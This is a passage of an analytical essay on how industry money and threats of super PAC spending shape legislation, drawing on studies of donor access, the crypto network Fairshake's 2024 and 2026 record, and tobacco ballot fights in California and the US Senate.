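| Issue that decides votes, no defence | 1,800 | 600 | Support the bill |
| Obscure issue, with defence | 180 | 300 | Side with the industry |
| Same, but the fight doubles attention | 360 | 300 | Support the bill |

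Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, made a similar case in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, when a super PAC network in favour of AI regulation was launching with plans to spend $50 million to $100 million. He argued that the network could offset more industry money than it spent, because the first ads in a primary make a candidate's name known and later ones add less. Spending on both sides would also draw more attention to AI, which the public already wanted regulated. Eth thought the industry's backing might even hurt a candidate, and saw an early sign of this when Alex Bores, the industry's first target, campaigned on its opposition to him.

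The defenders have a harder task than the example suggests, because the industry can instead threaten members whom nobody has promised to protect. If it needs only ten of them to stop a bill, defending one prominent ally does little good.

The legislator is also guessing every number in this calculation. If she believed the attack would move 5,000 voters, the tipping point would rise to 4.2%, and she might give in even on a fairly salient issue. A super PAC therefore benefits when legislators overestimate how many votes it can move. A member who expects to win by 20 points should ignore these numbers, but may not. Alexander thinks politicians who have lasted long enough to matter never quite believe their seats are safe.

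### Evidence from access, share prices and policy

The best experiment on how legislators treat donors tested access to meetings. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that was asking House members to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. The group emailed 191 offices, asking each to meet with about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. Each email described them, at random, as either "local constituents" or "local campaign donors".

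About half the offices offered no meeting, whichever email they received. But 12.5% of offices sent the member of Congress or the chief of staff when the email mentioned donors, compared with 2.4% when it mentioned constituents. The emails never claimed that the donors had given to that particular member, so offices may have been responding partly to money the donors might give later, perhaps to an opponent. Kalla and Broockman say that research that counts only donations is like judging the role of guns in robberies by the number of shots fired.

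Access to members does not necessarily change policy. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions in the two groups, which is too few to tell whether the meetings affected support for it.

Share prices offer a more direct test of whether companies gain. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) covered nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms. It compared firms that had backed a narrow winner with firms that had backed a narrow loser, and found no difference in share prices afterwards. The data rule out an average gain above 0.3% of a firm's value. *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey, 2013) had found a gap of 1.7% to 6.8%, but in a smaller set of close special elections. The larger study is the safer guide, though a 0.3% gain would still be worth $300 million to a $100 billion company.

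The null result is evidence against the idea that companies profit by getting their friends elected. It is much weaker evidence against the threat model, in which both candidates in a close race have already given in and the company hardly cares who wins. A better test of threats is whether share prices move when the law changes how much companies can give. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examined such changes, which affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving, and found no apparent effect on the value of the firms involved. This is a problem for the threat model, because a cap on spending also limits how much a company can threaten to spend. Investors may have assumed that companies would find another way to use the money, but if threats were worth billions to an industry, its share prices should probably have moved.

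Studies of policy also have mixed results. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. The side with more resources won only slightly more often, and on most of the issues nothing had changed four years later. Rich and poor groups were often on the same side, which makes the effect of money hard to see. The existing law may also already favour whoever was powerful when Congress wrote it. This inertia helps an industry that wants no new law but hinders one that wants federal preemption of state AI laws.

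Business seems to do worse in fights that voters notice. According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The issues that unite all of business are often the ones voters notice.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the views of average Americans, affluent Americans and interest groups. After accounting for the views of the affluent and the groups, it found that average citizens had almost no independent influence, while business groups had a good deal. Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class usually want the same thing. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two disagreed on only 185 of the proposals,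 and that the affluent got their way on just 53% of those.

That reply weakens the claim that the rich always win, but it has little effect on the finding about business groups. Neither side can say much about quiet politics, because the data include only proposals prominent enough for pollsters to ask about.

### Why industries spend so little

If threatening to spend is such a cheap way to change policy, more industries should be doing it. Alexander calculated that candidates, parties, PACs and small donors spent $5 billion on the 2018 elections, less than the $12 billion Americans spent on almonds that year. The oil industry takes in about $500 billion a year. With 2% of that, it could have spent twice as much on the elections as all of those groups combined.

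When AI investors and companies announced more than $100 million for super PACs in 2025, Eth argued that they could gain an effective veto over almost all AI legislation, as the crypto industry had over crypto legislation. Voters rarely changed their vote over either industry, Eth reasoned, so politicians had more to gain from pleasing donors. One reader objected that $100 million is not much money, and that if it could buy a veto, other industries would have bought theirs long ago.

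Chamon and Kaplan would answer that industries spend little because they get the rest of their influence from the threat of spending more. This explains low spending by industries that legislators already fear, but not why so few others have tried to become feared. Fowler and colleagues suggest that the returns are poor. They add that a corporate PAC raises its money from individual managers, none of whom gains enough from a policy to justify giving. This is Olson's collective action problem within a single firm. A super PAC can avoid it by taking millions from a company's treasury or from a few investors with a lot at stake. Such money was hard to use this way before 2010.

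Another reader thought that Fairshake's advantage must be skill or connections, since money is so easy to come by. In that case, a super PAC that copied it with the same budget could fail. Others suggested that money may work well only on issues that voters ignore, and voters do not ignore petrol prices. One predicted that no amount of money would keep legislators from regulating AI once it became frightening enough. In the example above, this would mean that the share of deserters had passed the tipping point.

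Salience and Olson's collective action problem together seem to explain most of the puzzle. Voters tend to already have opinions about the industries with the most money, and an industry with hundreds of firms will struggle to raise a large political fund. A threat to spend could therefore work for a rich industry with few firms and an obscure agenda, but probably only while the agenda stays obscure.

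### What would count as evidence of deterrence

Eth reported hearing that politicians around the country were asking consultants how to be "pro-AI". We would expect this if the threat of spending were deterring them, but the account is hearsay, and consultants benefit when their clients are afraid. A shortage of bills is also weak evidence of deterrence, since most bills fail anyway.

Researchers can test the effects of threats with experiments. Nyhan and Reifler (2015) sent state legislators letters warning that their reputations would suffer if fact-checkers caught them in a falsehood. The legislators who received the letters later made more accurate statements, according to a summary by PoliSciData. A researcher could likewise tell randomly selected legislators about a super PAC's plans, then compare the bills they sponsor with those sponsored by other legislators. However, legislators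 could ignore the letters without consequence, and a real super PAC would not let a researcher choose its targets at random.

Without an experiment, the most useful evidence would be a public change of position, such as a sponsor withdrawing from a bill soon after a super PAC announces its plans and before any election. Retiring members make a good comparison because nobody can threaten their re-election. If members facing close primaries abandoned the bill while retiring colleagues of the same party stayed with it, fear of the money would be the most likely explanation. If both groups left at the same rate, ordinary lobbying or a flaw in the bill would explain it better. A pledge of money to defend the members at risk would be a further test, because it should bring some of them back if the threat drove them away.

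## What did the crypto industry's Fairshake win and lose?

Fairshake is a network of three super PACs that cryptocurrency firms and their investors funded for the 2024 elections. Defend American Jobs backs Republicans, Protect Progress backs Democrats, and the main committee, also called Fairshake, spends on both parties' races. Few industries have threatened legislators this openly, which makes the network's record a useful check on Chamon and Kaplan's model of threats.

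### A large fund from a few firms

The industry's first big political spender was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Public Citizen reports that he spent more than $40 million before the 2022 midterms, mostly on Democrats, and later claimed to have given Republicans about as much through groups that hide their donors. FTX collapsed that November, and he is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

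Many of the surviving firms were in trouble with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of investments. By May 2024, four of the eight companies that had given to crypto super PACs had settled SEC charges or were fighting them. The SEC wanted nearly $2 billion from one of them, the payments company Ripple. Ripple had given the network $23 million, a donation that would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that penalty by just over one percentage point.

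The exchange Coinbase gave $23.5 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had invested in both companies, gave $11 million each. These four donors supplied two-thirds of the $102 million that the network had raised by then. With so few donors, Olson's collective action problem hardly arises. Astral Codex Ten puts Fairshake's total for 2024 at $260 million, three times what AIPAC raised. By White's count, the industry spent more than $130 million on that year's elections, leaving a large reserve for threats in 2026.

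Horowitz described the donors as "non-partisan, one issue voters". The network gives to friendly candidates in both parties and spends heavily against a few others. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase backs, grades politicians on crypto, but its grades don't determine whom Fairshake supports. Roberts (2024), a Fortune editor, asked the network's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, whether a pro-crypto candidate could do anything to lose its money. Vlasto replied that the network would make "an independent determination" based on several factors. Roberts found this worrying and predicted that the industry would waste its $85 million. But a vague threat can be useful, because a legislator who doesn't know how much support is enough may offer more.

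Public Citizen found that Fairshake's ads against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman, presented her as an untrustworthy politician and did not mention crypto or technology policy. The New Republic's *The Crypto Bros Are Taking Over Politics* notes that the ads against two other House Democrats, Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, did not mention either subject.

### Four defeats in 2024

Fairshake's reputation rests largely on four Democrats who lost after it spent against them or for their opponents.

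| Candidate | Fairshake's spending | Margin of defeat | What else was working against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katie Porter, California Senate primary | About $10 million | 16 points behind second place | A better-funded Democratic rival |
| Jamaal Bowman, New York House primary | $2.1 million | 17 points | $9.9 million from AIPAC's super PAC |
| Cori Bush, Missouri House primary | $1.4 million | Between 5 and 6 points | $5.2 million from AIPAC's super PAC |
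| Sherrod Brown, Ohio Senate | $40.1 million | Under 4 points | Donald Trump won the state by 11 points |

Porter would almost certainly have lost even without Fairshake's ads. California's primary sends the top two candidates to the general election, whatever their party. The Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Steve Garvey each took about 32% of the vote, and Porter took 15%, nearly 1.2 million votes behind Garvey. If the ads kept her out of the top two, they did so at less than $9 a vote, compared with the $200 that Sides and colleagues estimate for a Senate general election. Votes are probably cheaper in a primary, but that is a very large gap.

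The attack on Porter makes more sense as a warning to other politicians. Mueller (2025) reports in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, an investigation for the news site Semafor, that Porter had taken no real position on crypto. One crypto advocate told Mueller that Fairshake picked its campaigns to build a "mystique" so that nobody would dare cross it. When Porter blamed billionaires for her defeat, Vlasto thanked her for crediting Fairshake.

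Fairshake entered the two House primaries late. AIPAC's super PAC began attacking Bowman on 13 May, and Fairshake joined in on 14 June, eleven days before the vote, with about a fifth as much money. Bowman lost by too much for Fairshake's spending to have mattered. Bush lost by only about 7,000 votes, so Fairshake's ads could have decided the race if they switched one voter for every $400 spent. But AIPAC spent nearly four times as much, and voters in St Louis had already been seeing its ads for eight weeks when Fairshake's began.

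Mueller found that AIPAC's employees, PAC or super PAC had also spent money in 61 of the 65 races that Fairshake's network entered, including all 29 that the main committee entered. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance. AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates that year, when roughly 470 seats were on the ballot, so a group choosing 65 races at random would have shared about 50 with it. The timing and the testimony are better evidence. One person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told Mueller that its executives were always discussing what AIPAC would do, and another said the network was "pretty much just drafting off of" AIPAC. Fairshake's spokesman called the story "all BS".

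Bankman-Fried had done something similar. The Intercept (2022) reported that his super PAC spent more than $1 million against Nina Turner in an Ohio House primary, a year after a pro-Israel group had spent $2 million to beat her. A new group can look powerful for little money by joining a fight that a stronger ally is already winning. That probably explains why Fairshake spent against Bowman and Bush, neither of whom was an obvious target for a crypto group. It does not explain the Senate races, where AIPAC spent nothing against Brown. Nor does it explain the House races in Arizona, Texas and Washington that Mueller thinks Fairshake influenced most, because Fairshake spent more than AIPAC in those races and started earlier.

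Ohio is the strongest evidence of Fairshake's power. Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had been one of the industry's harshest critics. He lost to Bernie Moreno by about 206,000 votes, so about 103,000 voters switching sides could have decided the race. At $200 a vote, Fairshake's $40.1 million would have switched nearly twice that many. But this was the most expensive Senate race in the country, and extra ads do less when voters have already seen hundreds. If switching a voter there cost more than about $390, Fairshake didn't switch enough voters to decide the race. Moreno might well have won without the money, since Republicans also took the Democratic Senate seats in Montana and West Virginia, the other two on the ballot in states that Trump won easily. Tim Scott, Brown's successor as chairman, told a crypto conference that the industry "put Bernie Moreno in the Senate". That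 is possible, but only because Ohio's Republican lean had already made the race close.

Fairshake may have had more effect in Michigan, where it helped a Democrat. It spent a combined total of about $20 million supporting Elissa Slotkin there and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. Slotkin beat the Republican Mike Rogers by about 19,000 votes. If half of the money went to Michigan, switching one voter for every $1,000 would have been enough to decide the election. But it is unclear what the industry gained, because a different crypto group backed Rogers when he ran again in 2026.

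The 91% win rate that Fairshake claimed for 2024 doesn't reflect any of this. Stand With Crypto's endorsements that year were similarly cautious. White found that 32 of its 39 endorsed candidates were incumbents and that 27 of the 39 had at least a 90% chance of winning.

### What the industry got from Washington

Roberts later changed his mind about the 2024 campaign, writing that it had "worked stunningly well" (Roberts 2026, *The crypto world braces for Elizabeth Warren's return. Has anything changed?*). The industry had gained a friendly president, a new law and relief from the SEC, but Fairshake deserves more credit for some of these gains than for others.

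Fairshake deserves the least credit for the end of the enforcement cases. The SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase in February 2025, and its case against the exchange Kraken, another Fairshake donor, soon afterwards. The president appoints the SEC's commissioners, and Fairshake had stayed out of the presidential race. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes how radically the agency's approach changed once Trump took office and put Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry, in charge. The industry also paid for Trump's goodwill more directly. Ripple gave nearly $5 million to his inauguration, according to Mullins (2026), in *The Crypto Industry’s Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs*, and White counts $74 million from crypto companies and executives to Trump's PACs early in the 2026 cycle. Ripple's largest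 saving was unrelated to any of this and came in August 2024, three months before the election, when a judge set its penalty at $125 million instead of the nearly $2 billion the SEC wanted.

The new law, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, set rules for stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar. Several members whom Fairshake had helped elect sat on the committees that drafted it. But it passed the Senate 68 to 30, with eight more votes than it needed to overcome a filibuster, so it would still have passed if Moreno, Gallego and Slotkin had all voted no.

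The stronger argument is that the threat softened Democrats whom Fairshake never had to fight. Representative Chris Pappas of New Hampshire voted against two pro-crypto bills in 2024 and then prepared to run for the Senate. Stand With Crypto raised his grade from F to A within eight months of 2025, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto*. Brown, planning a comeback, promised to "keep an open mind". Both politicians faced competitive races and publicly changed their positions, as we would expect if the threat deterred them. Ordinary lobbying or the party's rethinking after an election loss could also explain some of these changes. Even so, Pappas's shift is better evidence of Fairshake's influence than its win rate.

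The industry's main goal was a larger bill, the Clarity Act, which would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), with the larger share going to the CFTC. Critics saw this as a way to escape strict supervision. The House passed a version in 2025. In January 2026 a Senate committee called off its vote after changes to the text cost the bill the support of several senators and of Coinbase itself. Banks were also fighting the industry over whether crypto firms could pay customers a yield on their holdings, which would compete with bank deposits. The Senate Banking Committee finally approved the bill in May, with the votes of all 13 Republicans and two of the 11 Democrats.

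Many Democrats objected that Trump, whose family had crypto businesses, would profit from the rules. Republicans added ethics provisions that covered the president, but Roll Call's *Revised GOP crypto package doesn’t assuage Democrats’ concerns* (2026) reported in July that these did not win Democrats over. On 15 September the bill got 49 of the 60 votes it needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) records that four Republicans and all the Democrats opposed it. Fairshake had spent $20 million supporting Gallego and Slotkin, but neither voted for the industry's most important bill.

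This was a serious failure of deterrence. The vote came seven weeks before an election, when the industry had more money ready than ever. One reason may be that Democrats expected to be attacked whatever they did. According to Mullins, Senator Elizabeth Warren had warned colleagues that most of the industry's money would be spent against them. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a threat works because giving in makes the attack less likely, so a Democrat who expected the ads anyway had nothing to gain by voting yes.

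The bill will die unless the Senate passes it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) considers passage by then unlikely and adds that House Democrats are discussing their own version with stronger protection for investors.

### The 2026 midterms

Fairshake claimed a 92% win rate for 2026, based on a spokesman's count of 86 wins in 93 races. White's breakdown showed that the network won every race where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It spent $154.5 million, about half of it backing candidates who lost.

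Fairshake lost three of the four competitive general elections it entered. The losing candidates it backed included Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. Fairshake won nine of the other 14 competitive races, which were mostly primaries. This fits the evidence that campaign spending changes more votes when voters can't rely on party labels, as in primaries. Andy Barr, for example, won Kentucky's Republican Senate primary with nearly $8 million in help from the industry, then held the seat for the party in November.

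Heavy spending in primaries could still fail. Mullins reports that crypto groups spent about $14.3 million on the Illinois primaries in March, including $12 million in failed attempts to defeat opponents. Most of that $12 million was spent against Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, who won the Democratic nomination for an open Senate seat and then the seat itself in November. The groups also spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in an Illinois House primary and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in a Florida one, and both men will take seats in Congress.

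The largest sum went to Ohio, where Brown was running in a special election against Jon Husted, the Republican incumbent. Crypto groups spent more than $40 million supporting Husted and $24 million opposing Brown, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. Brown won comfortably, even though the industry spent about 60% more against him than it had in Ohio in 2024, when he lost. The change in political conditions between the two elections mattered more than the ads.

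Attacking Brown also seems to have been poor strategy. He had already softened his position, and in May Republicans complained to Axios that Fairshake might leave him alone. If a critic who softens still faces $64 million in opposition spending, other critics have less reason to soften. The industry may have been trying to save a Republican Senate, since the Clarity Act's support came almost entirely from that party, but it will now have to deal with Brown. Roberts expects him to chair the Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC, the agency the industry wanted as its main regulator. He expects Warren to chair the Banking Committee.

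Fairshake's clearest success in November was in Nebraska, where Senator Pete Ricketts, who had voted for the Clarity Act, survived a strong challenge from the independent Dan Osborn. Fairshake spent about $13.5 million against Osborn, more than anyone else in the race, and its spokesman told Reuters that it was proud to have helped (Lang and Price, 2026, *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*). White points out that Osborn had also spoken well of crypto. Fairshake was protecting a seat on the Banking Committee rather than punishing a critic. Nebraska is very Republican, so Ricketts might have won without the help.

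The industry still has some of its power. Trump's appointees will run the SEC and the CFTC until his term ends, which limits what Warren and Brown can do. Crypto PACs spent about $170 million of a $260 million fund, so they have roughly $90 million left to threaten people with. But their threats may be less effective now that legislators have seen Brown survive the industry's most expensive attack yet.

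### Resentment of the money, or a Democratic year?

The 2026 losses may have happened because voters resented the industry's spending, in which case spending more could make things worse. Or the network may have backed too many Republicans in a year when Republicans did badly.

After Illinois, White was unsure whether the results showed a backlash or merely strong opponents, but later wrote that the November elections "brought a clearer answer". The general election is a poor test of a backlash. All three of Fairshake's losing candidates in competitive general elections were Republicans, and many Republicans with no help from the industry also lost that night. Democrats took a Republican Senate seat in Kansas, where the technology money on White's list comes to $81,000, too little for many voters to have noticed. Fairshake's network had spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans and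 $30 million supporting Democrats, so it would have done badly that night even if no voter had heard of it.

Primaries are a better test because a national swing between the parties doesn't affect them. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, with $30.8 million (64%) backing winners. Those winners included the Democrats Christian Menefee in Texas, Adrian Boafo in Maryland and Jasmine Clark in Georgia. These results are evidence against a general revulsion at crypto money, even among Democrats, who had the most reason to connect crypto with Trump.

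Ties to crypto caused some resentment. Lang and Price report that several progressive candidates successfully attacked their primary opponents over such ties, and candidates tend to repeat only the attacks that seem to work. But candidates who won after making these attacks may have won for other reasons, as may candidates who won after receiving $2 million. It would help to know whether Husted ran behind other Republicans on the Ohio ballot, or whether Democrats with crypto backing did worse than similar Democrats without it. The national swing seems enough to explain most of November's losses, while resentment may have lost the industry a primary or two.

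### Was crypto ever a public fear?

Most Americans who had heard of crypto did not trust it, but distrust is weaker than fear. Only about 17% of Americans had ever used it, according to the Pew figures in Public Citizen's report. Crypto's losses fall mainly on people who choose to buy it, so anyone who thinks it is a swindle can stay away, but workers who expect AI to take their jobs can't protect themselves by not using it.

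Crypto tests only half of the hypothesis, the claim that money wins while an issue is obscure. The industry won the GENIUS Act and some converts when few voters were watching. It then lost the Clarity Act, and there is little sign that many more voters were watching by then, so obscurity was evidently not enough. The banks were also a concentrated interest with money and lobbyists, and their opposition moved the bill from Wilson's client politics towards interest-group politics. Trump's businesses gave Democrats a reason to vote no that they could explain in a sentence, even to voters who knew nothing about the CFTC.

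Crypto provides almost no evidence about how super PACs fare on issues that decide people's votes, because nothing suggests that many people chose a candidate because of crypto in either year. Fairshake's ads avoided the subject. White notes that Vlasto now also runs Leading the Future, the largest of the AI super PACs that copied the method, and the method had never been tested on an issue that frightened many voters.

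## Why did tobacco money win some fights and lose others?

Few voters had strong opinions about crypto, but tobacco companies have had to campaign among voters who know their product kills. The US surgeon general concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. California held seven major statewide votes on tobacco between 1988 and 2022. These votes are easier to compare than elections between candidates because the state and the industry stay the same.

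Most of the figures below come from *Tobacco Industry Media Efforts to Defeat State Tobacco Control Ballot Initiatives*, a chapter in a National Cancer Institute monograph; *Undermining Popular Government* (Aguinaga, Macdonald and colleagues, 1995); *Tobacco Control in California, 2007-2014* (Cox, Barry and colleagues, 2014); and Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 56, Tobacco Tax Increase (2016)*.

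| Proposition | What it would do | Industry money | Health groups' money | Industry's main message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 (1988) | Add 25 cents a pack, partly for anti-smoking programmes | $21.4 million | $1.6 million | Doctors would get the money | Passed with 58% |
| 188 (1994) | Replace about 300 local smoking laws with a weak state one | $18.9 million | Little | The new rules would be "tough but fair" | Failed with 29% |
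| 10 (1998) | Add 50 cents a pack for early childhood programmes | – | – | – | Passed |
| 86 (2006) | Add $2.60 a pack for health care and prevention | $66.3 million | $16.2 million | Hospitals would get the money | Failed with 48% |
| 29 (2012) | Add $1 a pack, mostly for medical research | $47.7 million | $8.4 million | The money would feed a bureaucracy and leave the state | Failed with 49.8% |
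| 56 (2016) | Add $2 a pack, mostly for poor people's health care | $71 million | $35.5 million | Insurers and other special interests would get the money | Passed with 64.4% |
| 31 (2022) | Uphold a ban on most flavoured tobacco | – | – | – | Passed with 63.4% |

Spending alone does not explain these results. Health groups won in 1988 although the industry outspent them 13 to one, and lost in 2006 when the ratio was four to one. The industry's spending in 1988 may even have hurt it. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Tax Approved but Disputed AIDS Plan Fails* reports that the industry's controversial television ads made Proposition 99 one of the most visible measures on a crowded ballot. The size of the tax doesn't explain much either, since voters rejected a $1 tax and later approved a $2 one.

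The subject of the vote seems to matter more. The industry lost heavily on Propositions 188 and 31, which were about smoking rules and tobacco products. The National Cancer Institute chapter lists 42 state votes on tobacco between 1988 and 2006. The industry lost all eight on smoking in workplaces and public places, including four on weak rules it had proposed itself. It did better against tobacco taxes, where voters rejected six of 20.

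The industry lost 32 of the 42 votes, and the chapter concludes that the industry's advertising was generally ineffective. That conclusion seems too strong, because the industry hardly contested the votes it expected to lose, such as the 2004 tax increases in Montana and Colorado, where it spent only about $100,000 on each. Like Fairshake's win rate, the industry's record depends partly on which contests it took seriously.

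### Arguing about the money

The industry rarely defended smoking. In 28 of 34 ads it ran against tobacco taxes in seven campaigns, it argued that the revenue would not go where promised. Only two ads raised an adult's right to choose to smoke.

The tobacco industry had learned to keep its name out of campaigns by 1978, when Californians voted on Proposition 5, a ban on smoking in most indoor public places. Cox and colleagues reconstruct that campaign from the companies' internal documents. A poll for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, found that Californians had a very negative view of the industry, and its consultants advised the companies to stay completely out of sight. A secret steering committee of tobacco companies controlled Californians for Common Sense, the committee that publicly led the opposition. The ban began with a three-to-one lead and lost in all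 58 counties. So the industry could once win a vote on smoking itself, at least when voters did not see who was running the campaign.

The campaign against Proposition 29 used the same approach in 2012. Its first television ad showed a doctor who said she opposed smoking and had liked the measure until she read it. She warned of a huge bureaucracy that could spend the tax money in other states. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and their affiliates supplied $46.3 million of the campaign's $47.7 million, but taxpayer and business groups, most of them with financial or other ties to the industry, spoke to the press. The Los Angeles Times, which had supported the larger tax in 2006, opposed this one because of how the state would spend the money, and the industry cited the newspaper's opposition in its ads.

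Support for Proposition 29 fell from 67% in March to 53% in mid-May, and the measure got 49.8% of the vote in June. If the industry's ads caused that whole decline, they cost about $54 for each vote they changed, roughly a quarter of what Sides and colleagues estimate for a Senate election. The actual cost per vote was probably higher, because ballot measures often lose support as voters learn the details. Still, the $54 estimate fits the experimental evidence that ballot measures are easier to influence than general elections between candidates.

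An argument about spending is useful to an unpopular industry because it gives people who dislike the industry a reason to vote with it. A voter can dislike cigarettes, approve of taxing them and still reject a particular tax as badly written.

Proposition 188 raised no money, so the industry could not use that argument in 1994. It presented the measure as a set of restrictions on smoking, and the measure was leading before its defeat, according to CancerNetwork. Then the Public Media Center ran ads that took no position. The ads named Philip Morris as the main donor supporting the measure and the American Cancer Society as the main donor opposing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ad War Escalates in Battle Over Proposition 188*.

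In experiments by Ridout and colleagues, naming a group's donors did not make its ads backfire. Naming them may have had a larger effect in California, where voters already had strong opinions about both donors. But health groups were campaigning at the same time, so nobody can tell how many votes the neutral ads changed.

### From Proposition 29 to Proposition 56

Proposition 29 lost by 24,076 votes out of more than five million. Four years later a tax twice as large won by four million votes.

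The most obvious difference was money. The industry outspent health groups by more than four to one in 2006 and 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The tobacco tax fight is different this time around* (2016). A campaign official told the newspaper that the tax would lose again at that ratio. In 2016 the ratio was only two to one, largely because Tom Steyer, a billionaire investor, gave more than $11 million to support the tax. Polls showed support for the tax falling just three points between September and late October, even though the industry was running its most expensive campaign yet.

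The tobacco industry also spent earlier than its opponents. In 2012 it began advertising on 16 April, three weeks before Californians could start voting by mail. Health groups ran their first television ad on 8 May, the day mail voting began. About $6 million of the health groups' money arrived in about the last three weeks before the election, by which time nearly a fifth of respondents in their own poll had already voted.

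Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher who has long campaigned against the industry, concluded that health groups need enough money to get their message out but do not need to match the industry's spending (Glantz 2016, *Big Tobacco loses tax battle in California*). Votes in other states on the same day as California's support this. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tobacco Company Cash Crushes Tax Increases* (2017) reports that opponents in Colorado raised $18.2 million to supporters' $2.5 million, and a tax about the same size as California's failed. In North Dakota, opponents outspent supporters by about 170 to one and also won.

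It is hard to know in advance how much health groups must spend to beat the tobacco industry. In California they won with $1.6 million in 1988 but lost with $16.2 million in 2006. In Missouri they outspent the industry in 2006 and still narrowly lost.

The electorate had changed too. Only 31% of registered voters took part in the primary that decided Proposition 29, while nearly 14 million people voted on Proposition 56 in the presidential election of November 2016. The Democratic Party supported the tax and the Republican Party opposed it, so high turnout in a Democratic state probably helped. The larger electorate can't be the whole explanation, because Proposition 86 failed in a November election. The decline in smoking doesn't fully explain the result either. About 12.6% of Californian adults smoked in 2012 and 9.4% in 2016, so even if all the people behind that drop had switched from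 opposing the tax to supporting it, they would account for only three of the 15 points the health groups gained.

The campaign's budget for broadcasting changed more between 2012 and 2016 than its message did, though campaigners often credit better ads. Cox and colleagues think the 2012 campaign erred by showing a series of medical experts and mostly not criticizing the tobacco companies. Glantz, a co-author of the study, had appeared in two of those ads, so this is partly a participant's view of his own side's mistakes. In 2016 the campaign asked voters whom they trusted, a message that a supporter from the American Lung Association described to KPBS, a public broadcaster, as very effective. One of the 2012 ads, called "Who do you trust?", had asked much the same question. New disclosure laws had also made the industry's role easier to see in 2016.

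The design of the tax may explain who funded the campaign for it. Proposition 56 directed most of its revenue, expected to be at least $1 billion in the first full year, to the state's health programme for people on low incomes. Hospitals, doctors, insurers and a care workers' union therefore had a concentrated interest in passing it. The hospital association gave $10.1 million, about 1% of the revenue expected in that first year.

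This arrangement let the industry call the measure a "special interest tax grab". The same arrangement had failed in 2006, when hospital corporations supplied more than $10 million of the supporters' $17.6 million, according to Consumer Watchdog, and the industry's ads attacked the hospitals. A wealthy ally can fund a campaign while giving opponents their best argument against it, though in 2016 the money evidently helped the supporters more than the argument hurt them.

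### The McCain bill

The industry used the same tactic in Congress, where it had to influence only a minority of senators. In June 1997 the tobacco companies agreed with state attorneys general to pay $368 billion over 25 years and accept limits on advertising, in return for immunity from lawsuits. Senator John McCain, a Republican, turned the deal into a much tougher bill, which the Commerce Committee approved by 19 votes to one.

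The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* reports that the bill added $1.10 to the price of a pack, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more control over tobacco and replaced immunity with an annual limit on what the companies would pay in lawsuits. It was meant to cut youth smoking by 60% in ten years. The companies said it would bankrupt them, withdrew their support and started advertising against it.

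Estimates of what the companies spent vary. CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* puts it at $40 million and the Monitor at $50 million, while McCain told the Senate he had heard $100 million. The ads attacked the bill as an unfair tax and an expansion of government. They prompted a flow of messages to Congress and overwhelmed the health groups' ads. A speech in the Congressional Record (1998) pointed out that the companies' offer of a year earlier would have raised prices by about 62 cents a pack. That was more than half of the increase they now called a tax on working people.

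On 17 June 1998, 57 senators voted to end debate on the tobacco bill and 42 voted against, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress*. Ending debate required 60 votes, so the bill died despite majority support. Under this rule, an industry needs only 41 senators to block a law but 60 to pass one. The same rule later stopped the crypto industry's Clarity Act.

Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco-Free Kids Files FEC…* quotes a Wall Street Journal report about a closed meeting on the day the Senate voted on McCain's bill. Senator Mitch McConnell, who ran the Senate Republicans' campaign committee, told colleagues that the industry would run television ads supporting those who voted to kill the bill. He had also advised the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that there was no need to fear voters' revenge. In the legislator's calculation described earlier, the ads would win back some of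 the votes that siding with the industry might lose. Calling the bill a tax had already made that loss smaller.

Money was only one reason the bill failed. Time's *Up in Smoke* reports that McConnell hated the bill from the start and advised Lott to move the process along rather than be run over by it. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids found that senators who voted against the bill had received nearly four times as much tobacco money as its supporters, but the industry would have given more to its allies even if the money changed no votes. The best evidence that the advertising mattered is that the senators' public arguments for killing the bill closely followed the ads.

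Later in 1998, 46 states settled with the companies for $206 billion over 25 years. The industry paid much less than it had first offered, though the two sums are not strictly comparable because the settlement covered fewer states and imposed fewer rules. Congress did not give the FDA authority over cigarettes until 2009.

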